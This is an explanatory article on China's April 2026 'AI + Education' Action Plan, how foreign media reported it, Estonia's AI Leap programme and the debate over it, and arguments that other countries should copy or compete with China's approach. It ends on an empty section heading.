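# International commentary on China's April 2026 "AI Plus Education" plan

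## What China's plan says and how it became known abroad

The "AI + Education" Action Plan is a Chinese government policy for teaching people about artificial intelligence (AI) and using AI to help run schools and universities. The Ministry of Education published it in April 2026 with four other central bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Data Administration. English-language news often calls it "AI Plus Education". The plan runs to 2030 and covers everything from primary school to adult education. China's basic education system alone has more than 220 million pupils, according to *AI powers China's education transformation drive*.

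Some commentators outside China see the plan as a lead that their own countries should match, or at least as a model to study. Others doubt that China can deliver it, or object to the monitoring and political teaching it contains. In Estonia, the commentator Kristjan Port argued that the plan forces other countries to decide what to do in their own classrooms. Much of this disagreement depends on what the ministries ordered, which is less than many headlines suggested.

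The plan has three dates, and reports use different ones. The ministries dated it 2 April 2026, the website record lists it as "generated" on 8 April, and the Ministry of Education posted it on 10 April. All three dates appear in the English translation of the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University produced in July.

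The five bodies want the integration of AI and education to have "basically taken shape" by 2030. By then they also want AI teaching at every stage of schooling, general AI education for the wider public, more and better AI specialists, and for China's new form of "smart education" to rank "among the best in the world" in global influence. These goals have no numerical targets for the share of schools, hours of teaching or results, so it will be hard to show in 2030 that the plan succeeded or failed.

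### What the ministries want done

The body of the plan lists sixteen numbered measures, starting with teaching about AI. Primary and secondary schools should offer AI-related courses "fully, in sufficient quantity, and with high quality", a stock phrase that Chinese officials also use for other subjects they do not want schools to skimp on. The purpose is AI literacy, which means knowing what AI systems do, how to use them and when not to trust them. Local authorities write the curriculum guidelines and set the content and class hours. Rural and remote schools can use courses from national online platforms.

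Under the plan, there will be a national AI literacy standard for teachers and training for all of them. The ministries also want AI included in the teacher qualification examination and in certification. This is one of the few measures with an obvious means of enforcement, since new teachers normally have to pass that examination.

The measures on pupils' own learning are vaguer. The ministries want developers to build "intelligent learning companions" but do not describe one. The Chinese Ministry of Education's earlier *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), which covers AI, such as chatbots, that produces text, images or other material on request, gives an example of a similar study partner. This partner diagnoses what a pupil has and has not mastered, then picks exercises to match and updates them as the pupil answers.

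Such software needs data, and two of the plan's measures provide for collecting it. Under measure 6, schools or authorities (the text does not specify which) set up digital records for students and use them to adjust each student's "learning pathways" to ability, characteristics and interests. Under measure 12, they build "student user profiles" through big data analysis, alongside wider use of smart devices. Both amount to a student profile, a digital record of a pupil's work and behaviour that helps determine what the pupil learns next. Measure 6 also provides for AI models for ideological and political education, the compulsory teaching of the Communist Party's doctrine and values.

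The Chinese Ministry of Education sets out how AI should help teachers with lessons. Before class, AI helps analyse pupils' current level, generates materials and simulates how the lesson might run. During class, "intelligent systems" take part in the teaching and run virtual experiments. Afterwards, they mark homework, answer questions and tutor pupils. The stated aim is to reduce teachers' workload. The same measure also has AI analyse "classroom teaching behavior", with the stated aim of helping teachers improve. It does not mention cameras or recordings, or specify who sees the results.

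The plan gives officials their own set of data and forecasting tools, which the ministries call an "intelligent education brain". Officials would use these tools to predict population changes and the demand for skills, then move resources and open or close university majors accordingly. The measure also covers using AI to write examination questions, assemble papers, invigilate and mark, to evaluate pupils over the whole course of their learning, and to analyse monitoring data for warnings about campus safety.

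The state intends to build much of the underlying technology itself. It will organise the development of large models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with separate models for different stages of education. A national platform will supply computing power, and the best applications will go onto the national education platforms. The stated reason is that localities and universities should not waste resources by each building a poor version of the same thing.

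Part V, on what the ministries call the "development ecosystem", gets little attention in the news reports, though three of its four measures matter for arguments abroad. Measure 13 commits the ministries to "AI social experiments" and to a scientific assessment of how technology affects education. The text does not require the ministries to wait for the findings before spreading AI through the schools. Under Measure 15, China will share AI courses in several languages, education models and AI agents with other countries. It will also participate deeply in writing international rules for AI education through bodies such as UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

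The safeguards are in measure 16. The ministries want graded security standards for AI applications, a security review to keep the models' output "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good", and usage rules for the products and devices that enter schools. They also want a system of assessment, registration, monitoring and emergency response. The dangers they list are forgery and fraud, academic misconduct, leaks of private information and, more unusually, more intense competition for exam marks. A parent could not easily invoke any of these provisions. The text has no rule on consent, on how long a school may keep a pupil's record, on who may look at it, or on the age at which a child may use a chatbot. China's general law on personal information covers part of this, but the plan does not refer to it.

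The 2025 guide is a good deal stricter. In it the Chinese Ministry of Education bars primary pupils from using open-ended generation on their own, and asks local authorities to keep a "whitelist" of approved tools. Teachers may not use generative AI as a substitute for teaching, nor let it answer pupils' questions directly. That last rule sits awkwardly beside a plan that promotes "intelligent grading, question answering, and tutoring". One could reconcile the two by keeping a teacher between the machine and the pupil, but the plan sets no such condition. (The guide is not perfectly consistent either. It allows AI "digital teachers" to answer questions in places that are short of human ones.)

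### Orders, encouragement and local choice

The English translation of the plan reads like a long string of commands because the translators put "shall" into nearly every sentence. The Chinese original (教育部 [Ministry of Education], 2026) mostly uses bare verbs, such as "build", "promote", "explore" and "encourage", which differ in force.

| Measure | Verb in the Chinese text | What it amounts to |
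|---|---|---|
| AI courses in primary and secondary schools | 开齐开足开好, "offer in full" | An instruction; localities settle content and hours |
| AI in teacher qualification examinations | 纳入, "incorporate" | An instruction without a start date |
| Digital records for students | 建设, "build" | An instruction to no named body |
| AI as a foundation course at universities | 推动, "promote" | A push, short of a requirement |
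| Large-scale tests of teachers' AI skills | 鼓励, "encourage" | Optional for localities and schools |
| Evaluation of pupils over the whole course of their learning | 探索, "explore" | A trial |
| "AI + Education" in local and school development plans | 要, "must" | A duty on every locality and school |

The explicit "must" in the last row comes from Part VI, on implementation. Localities and schools must put "AI + Education" into their development plans, write implementation plans that suit "their own actual circumstances", and set up demonstrations. They largely decide what goes into those plans.

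The plan does not specify any sum of money. Measure 14 describes only a "diversified input mechanism", in which the government leads and universities, companies and society contribute, and it favours buying in services. Part VI adds that the planning agency will support projects "that meet requirements". The plan sets no penalties for a school or county that does little, although the ministries intend to supervise the use of AI through regular data. It is still more than a wish list, because the covering notice tells recipients to implement it conscientiously, and ministries can follow a loose national text with tighter rules, as the Ministry of Education did in November.

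AI lessons are mandatory in many parts of China, but cities set the number of hours. China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026) reported that Beijing requires at least eight class hours of AI a year for every pupil, as the director of the city's education commission said at the news conference on the plan. A primary school principal from Shenzhen said all 1,508 of her pupils have at least one AI lesson a month, a practice her school has followed since 2021. Hangzhou made AI courses compulsory in its primary and secondary schools before the plan appeared, according to Nurmamat's *China's Hangzhou makes AI classes compulsory in schools amid nationwide push* in the South China Morning Post.

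### The policies before and after

The 2030 deadline predates the plan. In November 2024 the Chinese Ministry of Education told provinces to make AI education "basically" universal in primary and secondary schools by 2030, in a notice that CSET translated as *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024). The notice is narrower than the plan, since it mainly covers lessons about AI and barely covers the use of AI in administration. It is firmer than the plan on funding. Local governments "must increase investment in AI education", and schools must budget for its basic costs.

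In April 2025 the ministry and eight other departments issued a guideline on digital education. China Daily's *New guideline stresses on AI-based education* (2025) described it as bringing AI into teaching, learning, assessment and research. The guide to generative AI followed in May, along with a companion guide that sets out what pupils of each age should learn about AI. Xinhua's *China advances AI curriculum to cover full basic education* (2025) gave voice recognition and image classification as examples of what primary pupils would encounter. The April 2026 plan includes a promise to keep improving the companion guide.

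In the same month, the Ministry of Education (教育部) published a white paper on smart education, *中国智慧教育白皮书* (2025). *China's AI Education Experiment*, an article in the American newsletter ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology and policy, calls white papers "authoritative records of government positions". Schools can learn from them what the Party would like to see, but they are not orders. The article highlights four favoured uses of AI: saving teachers' time, improving rural schools, analysing biometric data on students and helping pupils with disabilities. The white paper's chapter on practice has one section on training people in AI and another on spreading its use, the same division the plan later made between Parts II and III. Both documents also include the idea of using AI "before, during, and after class".

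The plan draws its immediate authority from the opinions on the "AI+" initiative that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2025, which the ministries cite at the start of the plan. The initiative is meant to bring AI into most parts of the economy and public life, and the plan in effect applies it to education. Much less of the plan was new in April 2026 than a first-time reader would have supposed. It brings together measures the education ministry had been promoting for a year and a half, and adds national infrastructure and the backing of the departments that handle planning, industry, science and data.

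The 2024 notice had asked officials to "explore" putting AI literacy into the evaluation of students. On 17 November 2026 the ministry's general office signed an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary pupils. *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (2026), an article on the Chinese education news site 中国教育新闻网, carried the full notice on 30 November. The ministry now requires localities to include pupils' AI literacy both in the system by which they assess the quality of education and in the "comprehensive" evaluation of each student, which looks beyond examination marks. Localities must also monitor AI literacy regularly at each stage of schooling.

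The framework has twelve indicators under four headings, which a ministry official explained to China Youth Daily (杨, 2026, *将学生人工智能素养纳入教育质量评估体系*). Values means above all that humans stay in charge. Knowledge covers the basic principles of AI and its effects on society. Skills include turning a real problem into tasks that AI can help with, then checking and correcting its output. Thinking means weighing the technology's strengths and limits. Primary pupils get first-hand experience, junior secondary pupils work on understanding and application, and senior secondary pupils take on complex tasks.

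The official also said schools should judge pupils by what they do in practical tasks, and warned them on no account to turn the requirements into new exam targets that add to pupils' burden. It is unclear whether schools can avoid this once AI literacy counts in a student's evaluation. The ministry said it needed the framework because schools faced "unclear AI literacy goals and a lack of guidance for teaching", according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026). This is surprising, since a notice two years earlier was supposed to make AI teaching universal.

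The November notice cites the long-term outline for education up to 2035 and a five-year plan for the sector, but does not mention the April plan. The link between the notice and the April plan comes from Xinhua, the state news agency, which covered both in one story for foreign readers in *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026), and again on 4 December in *Int'l experts explore teachers' evolving role as AI reshapes education* (2026). The pairing is reasonable, but it is the November notice, not the April plan, that makes AI literacy part of pupils' evaluation.

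### How foreign readers learned of it

Some foreigners were following China's policy on AI in schools before the plan existed. The Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025), a briefing with information up to September 2025, included the November 2024 notice. In January 2026 Michigan Public (2026) carried a report by the American broadcaster NPR from a Beijing primary school. After describing the long American debate about AI in schools, the report said that in China "the authorities have taken a stand", and quoted a teacher who said the ministry required AI in the information technology curriculum. Audiences abroad had therefore already heard that AI lessons were compulsory in China.

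The ministry presented the plan at a news conference on Friday, 10 April. CGTN's *China to include AI in teacher exams and transform education system* (2026), from the state's international broadcaster, appeared by 11:07 that morning. The Chinese government's English website posted Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026) shortly before two that afternoon. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, had published its own story by 14 April, when ForkLog's *China Unveils AI Integration Plan for Education* (2026), on a technology news site, credited it. Trivium China's *MoE releases new AI + Education plan* (2026), from a Chinese policy tracking service, came out the same day. Caixin Global's *China Unveils National 'AI+Education' Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026) followed on 16 April and gave the issue date as 8 April. Trivium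 and Caixin wrote for subscribers, so foreign readers who had no subscription and could not read Chinese relied heavily on state media and on sites that rewrote other people's reports.

These early stories were less precise than the plan itself, overstating some parts and understating others. The ministries wrote that they would "promote" AI becoming a foundation course at universities, but CGTN reported that universities "will be required" to offer it, and China Daily that they "are required" to. The requirement later appeared in the headline of an article on the recruitment site Academic Jobs, *China Mandates AI as Public Required Course in Universities*. Xinhua made the plan sound more tentative than it was. It wrote that China "plans to launch" the initiative and called the plan a "proposal" that "suggests" putting AI into teacher examinations, although the ministries had signed the plan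 eight days earlier and used an unqualified verb for that measure.

In the trade press, Asia Education Review's *China Deploys AI Plus Education Plan For School Students* (2026) mistakenly credited the plan with guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in classrooms. Those guidelines date from May 2025, and the plan never uses the term "generative AI". This error matters more than a wrong date because readers would think the plan contains the guidelines' limits on young children's use of chatbots, when it contains none.

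The omissions probably shaped opinion more than the errors did. The English reports on the plan from Xinhua, CGTN and China Daily cover courses, teacher training and lighter workloads, but leave out the AI models for political education, the digital records of students and the monitoring data. Xinhua and CGTN mention the analysis of classroom behaviour, but describe it as a service to teachers.

The full English translation is dated 13 July, three months after the plan came out. Its introduction, which also appears on the web page for CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, lists "improving the effectiveness of classroom surveillance of teachers and students" among the plan's main uses of AI. The word "surveillance" is the editors' own, and their phrase combines two separate measures in the plan, one on analysing teaching behaviour and the other on monitoring data for campus safety. Foreign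 readers who saw only this introduction would have had a quite different impression of the plan from those who saw only the April news. Some background material was available in English well before the plan came out, including CSET's translation of the guide to generative AI, dated 14 October 2025. CSET's translation of the November 2024 notice did not appear until 28 July 2026, twenty months after the original.

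## Kristjan Port's commentary and the Estonian debate

Kristjan Port, who works at Tallinn University and comments on technology, responded to the plan in April 2026 on ERR (Eesti Rahvusringhääling), Estonia's public broadcaster. Port (2025) had already spoken about education a year earlier, discussing how to develop general skills in *Suhe teadmistesse või inimestesse?* ("A relationship with knowledge or with people?").

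In his commentary, Port claimed that China's experiment will force other countries to decide about AI in their own classrooms. He also questioned the traditional authority of human teachers. The account of the commentary does not include his reasons or examples.

The two claims are independent. A country that felt forced to decide could keep AI out of its schools, leaving its teachers' position unchanged. Teachers could also lose authority in a country where nobody had heard of China's plan, because their pupils have chatbots at home. The first claim is also weaker than it may sound, since a country can "decide" without copying China, for example by banning AI.

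### AI Leap

Estonia had already decided to bring AI into its schools when Port commented on China's plan. In February 2025, more than a year before the plan, President Alar Karis and the education minister, Kristina Kallas, launched AI Leap (TI-Hüpe), a national programme that gives upper secondary pupils and their teachers AI tools and training. The name recalls Tiger Leap, the programme that brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The first stage, from September 2025, was meant for about 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers, the size of a city's pilot scheme in China. Vocational schools were to follow a year later.

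Pupils get learning apps built on ChatGPT and on Google's Gemini. By May 2026, 130 schools had signed contracts for the ChatGPT app, and by August more than 5,000 teachers had received tools and training. Much of the work with teachers takes place in study groups at their own schools, and the programme also produces subject-specific teaching materials.

Estonia's approach differs most from China's in who builds the technology. While China uses models developed under state direction, Estonia relies on American companies' models for a school system that teaches in a language with only about a million speakers. The Institute of the Estonian Language has therefore begun to test how safe these models are and how well they handle Estonian language and culture. It plans to extend the tests to school subjects. The tests can help Estonia compare models, but they give it little influence over what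 future models will be like.

China's April 2026 plan came too late to have influenced AI Leap, but its earlier notice on AI education dates from November 2024, three months before the Estonian launch, so the dates alone cannot show whether China had any influence. AI use within Estonia was a more obvious reason for the programme. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, cites research by Granström and Oppi which found that 90% of upper secondary pupils had already used AI for learning at the start of 2024, and that ten months later 47% of teachers had never used it in their work. The article concludes that pupils had made their own AI leap years before the official one.

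### What happened in schools

Teachers seem to have caught up quickly. In a spring 2026 survey of AI Leap's teacher programme, 95% of the nearly 800 teachers who took part had started using AI at work, as Õpetajate Leht also reported. Most used ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini.

The 47% and 5% figures for non-users are not directly comparable. The earlier research covered teachers before the programme existed, while the 2026 survey was part of a programme meant to get teachers working with AI. Teachers who join such a programme and answer its survey are probably keener than the rest. A teacher who tried ChatGPT for one worksheet could also count as a user, as could one who plans every lesson with it. The survey is decent evidence that AI has become ordinary among teachers in AI Leap, but weak evidence about the quality of their lessons.

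Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes how a participant in AI Leap's pupil programme visited five upper secondary schools between February and April 2026 and interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers. The interviewer was distrustful at first, having noticed more and more AI-written texts at a school speech competition in 2024, and wanted to find out whether the programme was good for Estonia. The gap between schools surprised the interviewer most. In some schools, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password.

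This happened in a small country with a long record of putting computers in schools, several months into a programme that included training, though five schools are too few to show how common it is. About a third of the schools in AI Leap had no active study groups for teachers by August.

A teacher of mathematics, computing and English at Märjamaa upper secondary school asked colleagues in Facebook groups what teachers need to cope in the age of AI. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Mida õpetajad tegelikult vajavad, et tehisintellekti ajastul toime tulla?* (2026), they answered that they needed time, practical examples, training, clear agreements and the chance to learn from others' experience. The teacher thought colleagues were interested enough but short of time. People who reply to such a post are hardly a representative sample, but their answers raise a problem for any government that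 promotes AI as a way to save teachers' time, as China's does. Teachers have to spend time on AI before it can save them any, so someone has to reduce their other work to make room for it.

### The case for bringing AI in

Kallas defends AI Leap by arguing that keeping AI out of schools is more dangerous than letting it in, though many people fear that pupils who use chatbots will stop thinking for themselves. "If you regulate AI out of school, you're risking significant cognitive decline," the minister said in Politico's *Kristina Kallas* (2026), an interview that her party, Eesti 200, reposted in May. She argued that students will use AI in any case, so schools should train them to use generative AI in ways that help them learn.

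The evidence is stronger for the first part of the argument than for the second. Pupils do use AI whether or not their school has a policy, as the 90% figure from before AI Leap shows. A school that bans AI can keep it out of lessons but has much less control over homework. It is plausible that pupils who learn to use AI at school will use it better than those left to themselves, but this does not follow from the first part. Schools could instead give pupils more practice in letting AI think for them.

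An AI Leap study now under way with more than 9,000 pupils may help to settle this. The University of Tartu is running it with Stanford University and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's involvement gives researchers access to data they could hardly get otherwise. It also means that a supplier is helping to study its own product, so it will matter who controls the analysis and whether the partners publish disappointing results.

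Kallas and Port agree that countries cannot avoid a decision, but her reason does not depend on China. Estonian pupils would have had chatbots on their phones even if Beijing had never published a plan. If she is right about what is putting pressure on schools, Port's first claim is wrong about the cause, at least for Estonia. China could still affect later choices, such as how young pupils should start or how much of a teacher's work to hand to AI.

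### Who decides, and for whom

Andra Siibak, a professor of media studies at the University of Tartu, objects to the way adults make these decisions. In her article *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026), she argues that AI often enters education as a quick fix, while children's rights, voices and real needs remain marginal. Her criticism applies to both Port's first claim and Kallas's policy, because they treat the decision as one for countries to make and include pupils only as users.

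Her concern about monitoring predates the Chinese plan, and her examples come from Estonia. In slides from March 2025, Siibak (2025) warned about the spread in education of what she and her colleague Kikerpill call *jubejälgimine*, roughly "creepy surveillance". They define it as largely aimless monitoring that intrudes on people's privacy, with the vague purpose of preventing something bad but unspecified that is supposedly about to happen. Her example was Clanbeat, an app that offers class teachers real-time information on how their pupils are sleeping and how they feel at the start of the day or week. She also pointed out that such technology would let teachers know things about pupils before meeting them.

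A supporter of such an app could reply that a teacher who learns that a child has not slept for a week may be able to help. That is fair if the school has a particular problem in mind and a plan for dealing with it. Siibak's definition concerns schools that collect the data first and look for a use later. Estonians who object to China's student profiles face similar questions at home about Clanbeat, but the app is not part of AI Leap, so it is not evidence that the national programme monitors pupils in this way.

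Estonians disagree about how cautious to be with data. Siibak's article appeared in a 2026 issue of Riigikogu Toimetised, the Estonian parliament's journal, in which other contributors wanted the country to get more value from its data. One called for simpler law on the use of health data, arguing that it could save lives.

The critics' concerns have received some attention within AI Leap. The foundation that runs the programme commissioned an independent analysis from the University of Tartu's ethics centre, whose working group identified twelve risks. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), these include unreliable grading, data protection, changes in the teacher's role and the future of Estonian language and culture. The group concluded that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if the aims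 of education guide the use of technology. It also assessed what the state, schools, researchers and technology companies could do to reduce the risks.

AI Leap deserves credit for paying for this analysis, though it came out in September 2026, a year after the first stage began. Estonia and China both started before they had the answers, though they differ greatly in how openly people can argue about the policy.

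Other Estonian critics worry more about dependence on technology companies. *Estonia's education system in the winds of technological and legal change*, a chapter of the 2026 Estonian Human Development Report, describes the sector as having mixed success in keeping up with technology and law. It calls for quality standards across the digital technology market and an end to the current alignment with large corporations' interests. The particular danger is vendor lock-in, where a school system becomes so tied to one company's products that leaving would be too expensive or disruptive. Estonian pupils learn with ChatGPT and Gemini, so this puts more immediate pressure on the country than a plan from Beijing does. Having two suppliers helps, but teachers who have built their lessons around one app will not switch easily.

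### The teacher's place

Port's second claim has more support in Estonia than his first, but the support is limited. When nine in ten pupils had used AI and nearly half of teachers had not, many pupils knew more than their teachers about a tool that was changing schoolwork. That weakens a teacher's standing as the most knowledgeable person in the classroom. But the pupils' advantage applies only to knowledge of AI, not to the subjects teachers teach, and the spring survey suggests that the gap has narrowed.

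Õpetajate Leht's *Kõrgharidus püüab tehisaru arenguga sammu pidada* (2026), an article about universities, mentions predictions that many lecturers could soon lose their jobs and reports that AI avatars already teach some courses at San Francisco Bay University. Meelis Kull, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, told the newspaper that AI does not yet teach as well as people do. He said that even if it one day does, contact with lecturers and fellow students will remain an important source of motivation and inspiration for many learners.

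Kull's answer is a stronger defence of teachers' usefulness than of their authority. A teacher can inspire students without deciding what is correct or what mark an essay deserves. If AI took over those judgements, teachers might keep their jobs and their students' affection but lose much of the authority that Port was questioning.

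## The view that China has taken a lead others should match or study

Port expected China to put pressure on other countries. Some commentators abroad welcome that pressure because they see AI lessons as part of an international competition, and think China will end up with more engineers and more productive workers unless its rivals respond. Others welcome it because they see Chinese schools as a working example of how to teach with AI. The two views often appear together, but neither depends on the other.

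### The contest for talent

The contest argument is roughly that AI will largely determine which countries are rich and militarily strong, and that the leaders will be the countries with the most people who can build AI and use it well. On this view, schools can produce such people in large numbers if they start early and teach everyone, and because China has started, its rivals must respond.

Most of the Americans who argue this way did so before the April plan existed, in response to Beijing's compulsory lessons and older national policies. In May 2025 a group of chief executives wrote to lawmakers that the United States was "falling behind" countries such as China and South Korea, as Fortune (2025) reported. They claimed that teaching technology to every young American could add more than $660 billion a year to the economy and raise pupils' later wages by 8%. According to a later article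 in Fortune (2025), more than 250 executives signed the letter, including the heads of Microsoft, Airbnb and Uber, and they wanted computer science and AI to be compulsory for every pupil. If their figures are right, the United States should teach these subjects even if China does not, and the comparison with China serves to make the matter seem urgent.

That July eSchool News (2025), an American trade publication, went further and linked AI lessons to cybersecurity and military innovation. It quoted Liz Ngonzi of the International Social Impact Institute, who said that students fall a year behind for every month they are not "on board". Taken literally, this would put a pupil who started one year late twelve years behind. The University of Florida (2025) was calmer, asking whether this was a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into spending more on science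 education in the late 1950s. It saw value as well as risk in having no federal mandate. One advantage is that a mistake by one state does not affect the whole country.

American politicians were also thinking about competition before the plan came out. On 11 March 2026, three weeks before the plan's date, senators from both parties attended a summit on AI and education held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. The summit aimed to develop a strategy for American leadership, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI and Workforce Readiness* (2026). The centre found many of the ideas promising but thought turning them into federal policy would probably require broader regulatory reform.

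The argument changed little after April. In *Stop Banning AI in Schools*, a personal blog post from May, Penn (2026) claimed that China is remaking its education system "for more than a billion people". That figure is more than four times the number of pupils in China's schools, although the plan also covers the wider public.

*Why China is winning in tech*, written for Brookings by a scholar at Syracuse University, is the best American statement of the talent argument. It starts with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI model rivalled American systems in January 2025 and whose team had studied entirely in China. The author thinks Americans focus too much on chips and subsidies and too little on the schools and culture that produce talent. China has overtaken the United States in doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It also expected 12.22 million university graduates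 in 2025, more than twice the number of degrees the United States awards at all levels, though China has about four times as many people.

The author's recommendations, however, are to stop sorting children into higher and lower maths groups so early, to confront Americans' dislike of academic competition, and to give academic success the kind of prestige that sport has. They do not include AI lessons. DeepSeek's engineers had left school well before the ministry's 2024 notice on AI teaching, so their success is no evidence for copying China's policy on AI lessons, though it may be a good reason to study Chinese maths teaching.

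Outside the United States, writers more often describe the contest than urge their own country to join it. In Taiwan, 李's *不只跟美拚晶片 中國2億學生全面學AI 連上課表現都給機器分析* (2026) presented the April plan, alongside the struggle over chips, as early preparation for competing with the United States. The article also treated AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor schools. *Artificial intelligence goes to school*, a column in the Philippines' Inquirer, contrasted China's universal approach with a "market-driven and selective" American one and suggested that an early, structured start "may prove decisive" for the next generation of talent.

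Russian and Ukrainian coverage mostly concerned a different document, a five-year education plan that the State Council published at the end of June. The Russian technology site iXBT's *Китай вводит обязательное обучение искусственному интеллекту на всех уровнях образования* (2026) presented that plan as preparation for technological rivalry with the United States. In Ukraine, InternetUA's *Китай вимагає щоб усі школи країни навчали штучному інтелекту* (2026) connected it with Xi Jinping's campaign for dominance in advanced technology. The two judgements may not be independent, because iXBT names the American news agency Bloomberg as its source and InternetUA's text links to many Bloomberg stories. Neither article calls on its own country to respond. The Russian state broadcaster RT, in a story carried by Shanghai Sun as *China to bring AI into every classroom*, put less weight on rivalry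 and described the AI lessons as part of a wider update of Chinese schooling.

Another Ukrainian site, Gagadget, used the headline *Майбутня армія інженерів* ("Future army of engineers", 2026). Its Spanish edition called the policy a bet that Europe does not yet dare to copy, though Estonia had by then been running AI Leap for about ten months.

In India, the case for AI lessons can be made without presenting China as a threat. Hindustan Times' *From ‘Roti, Kapda, Makan’ to AI* (2026) argued that India may never build the largest models but could benefit greatly if schools treat AI as a foundational skill. Chatterjee (2026), in *India’s AI Future Still Needs Properly Equipped Schools*, was less hopeful, pointing to missing teachers and reports of children studying in cattle sheds.

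Chinese officials apparently argue from competition too. ForkLog, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that they called the plan a direct response to fierce competition from the United States, the European Union and Singapore, which had launched their own programmes. The Beijing teacher in NPR's January report, carried by Michigan Public, similarly said the earlier lessons were partly about "enhancing the country's competitiveness" by building a pool of skilled people. If countries justify their AI lessons by pointing to each other's programmes, they can adopt them without showing that the lessons work.

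### China as a working model

People who see China as a model usually start by pointing out that in a large class some pupils are bored and others are lost, and one teacher cannot write a separate lesson for each of them.

Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) described how a Beijing secondary school uses AI to teach maths to pupils at different levels. Before the lesson, an AI system analyses several weeks of each pupil's participation, homework and quiz results. Within minutes it produces question sequences for each level and individual homework, which teachers check and revise before use. A programming teacher at another Beijing school said an AI system now does the first check of pupils' code, which teachers used to read line by line. The time saved goes into planning and individual help.

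Carles Sierra, who directs the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute at the Spanish National Research Council, saw something similar in Shantou, a city in southern China. Pupils there worked through maths problems on tablets while the software looked for gaps in their earlier learning and adjusted the next question to suit. One pupil described getting stuck on a hard geometry problem. The software traced the mistake to a simpler idea from several years before, retaught it, and then returned to the problem. Teachers could see how long each pupil had studied and where they were struggling.

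This account comes from *Spanish scholar explores future of learning in the age of AI* (2026), an article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Sierra has worked on AI for four decades, so his opinion of the software would be useful, but the article does not quote a sentence from him. It paraphrases his view that AI can diagnose problems and personalise practice but cannot replace human judgement, emotional support or relationships. After Shantou he visited Squirrel Ai, the company that makes the software, and met its founder. The article gives no test results and does not report Sierra saying that China is ahead of Spain or any other country.

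Dmitry Fiskov, a Russian head teacher whose school is in the Novokuznetsk district of Siberia, was more enthusiastic. He returned from an exchange trip to China in November 2026, most impressed by a machine for marking written homework. He said it processes dozens of pieces of work in seconds, marks the mistakes and assigns grades by set criteria, then draws up a learning plan for each pupil. He called the prospects for AI in Chinese education astonishing.

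*Домашку проверяет ИИ* (2026), published by the regional news site VSE42.RU, took Fiskov's account from the Kuzbass education ministry rather than from Chinese media. The ministry described "smart education" as a key theme of Russian-Chinese cooperation. The trip also included a visit to iFlytek, a large Chinese AI company that sells software to schools. Both men saw what their hosts chose to show them. Their accounts are good evidence that such software exists and can impress an experienced visitor, but weak evidence about ordinary schools and no evidence that pupils learn more.

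In *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Reuters describes a school that goes much further than the one in Shantou. At Funan County Qinqing High School, in rural Anhui province, most of the 4,000 pupils are the children of migrant workers, and they learn their core subjects from AI-generated lessons on tablets. When a pupil struggles, the software asks questions instead of giving the answer. The headmaster, Yang Tianliang, credited the system with raising university admissions from below 60% to 90% in recent years, but Reuters could not verify the figures. Yang estimated that at least 200 other Chinese schools were trying similar systems, a tiny fraction of the total.

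### The Beijing conference

In August 2026, foreign academics, officials and teachers attended the Global Smart Education Conference in Beijing. Xinhua told foreign readers in *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026) that China's experiments had already put it "miles ahead of most peers".

This view was Xinhua's own, and none of the foreign or United Nations speakers in its report expressed it. Rabab Fatima, a UN under-secretary-general, said by video that using AI to make education more inclusive was an urgent task for all nations. Tonga's education minister, Mo'ale 'Otunuku, warned that AI must not become a privilege of the few. He also urged countries to develop local systems that respect their own languages and traditions, which is different from adopting China's.

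At the conference, iFlytek co-founder Nie Xiaolin said that in trials the company's new assistant for teachers had made lesson preparation over 60% more efficient and saved each teacher four to seven hours a week. Xinhua did not report how many teachers took part or how the company measured their time. Saving even four hours a week would matter a great deal to teachers, so the claim deserves an independent test.

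Xinhua also wrote that the plan marks a shift from pilot projects to "system-wide deployment and full implementation". A Reuters investigation published three months later partly supports this. It found that China's push "far outpaces efforts in the West" and that no other country had the same level of official coordination. Nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities had binding plans, and Shanghai required at least 30 hours of AI teaching a year in every grade. The United States relies on non-binding guidance and has no dedicated funding, according to a Stanford University index that Reuters cited.

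Classroom practice is less impressive. "Implementation is all over the place," said Ted Mo Chen of ClassIn, a Chinese education technology company. He thought few of the schools he had visited had integrated AI into the curriculum effectively, though his company may hope to sell them a solution. Reuters found government procurement records showing at least $31 million of spending on AI classroom equipment, training and platforms over the past year. That is about 15 cents per pupil, but Reuters thought the real total was probably far higher, because the spending is spread across thousands of local budgets and nobody adds it up.

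Reuters also reported that China had no standard framework for measuring AI literacy, but the ministry signed one the next day. Schools will have to use its indicators for a while before anyone can judge how pupils are doing. For now, China clearly leads in requiring AI lessons, but nobody has shown that it leads in what pupils learn from them.

Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026), published in June, is more modest than the agency's conference report. It describes a primary school in Shenyang where classrooms share only a handful of tablets. An English teacher there taught her pupils about the limits of AI by showing them how an image generator had drawn a character named Kitty as a cat. This is a more useful model for most foreign schools than a hall full of new products, because they could copy it right away.

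### How stories travel

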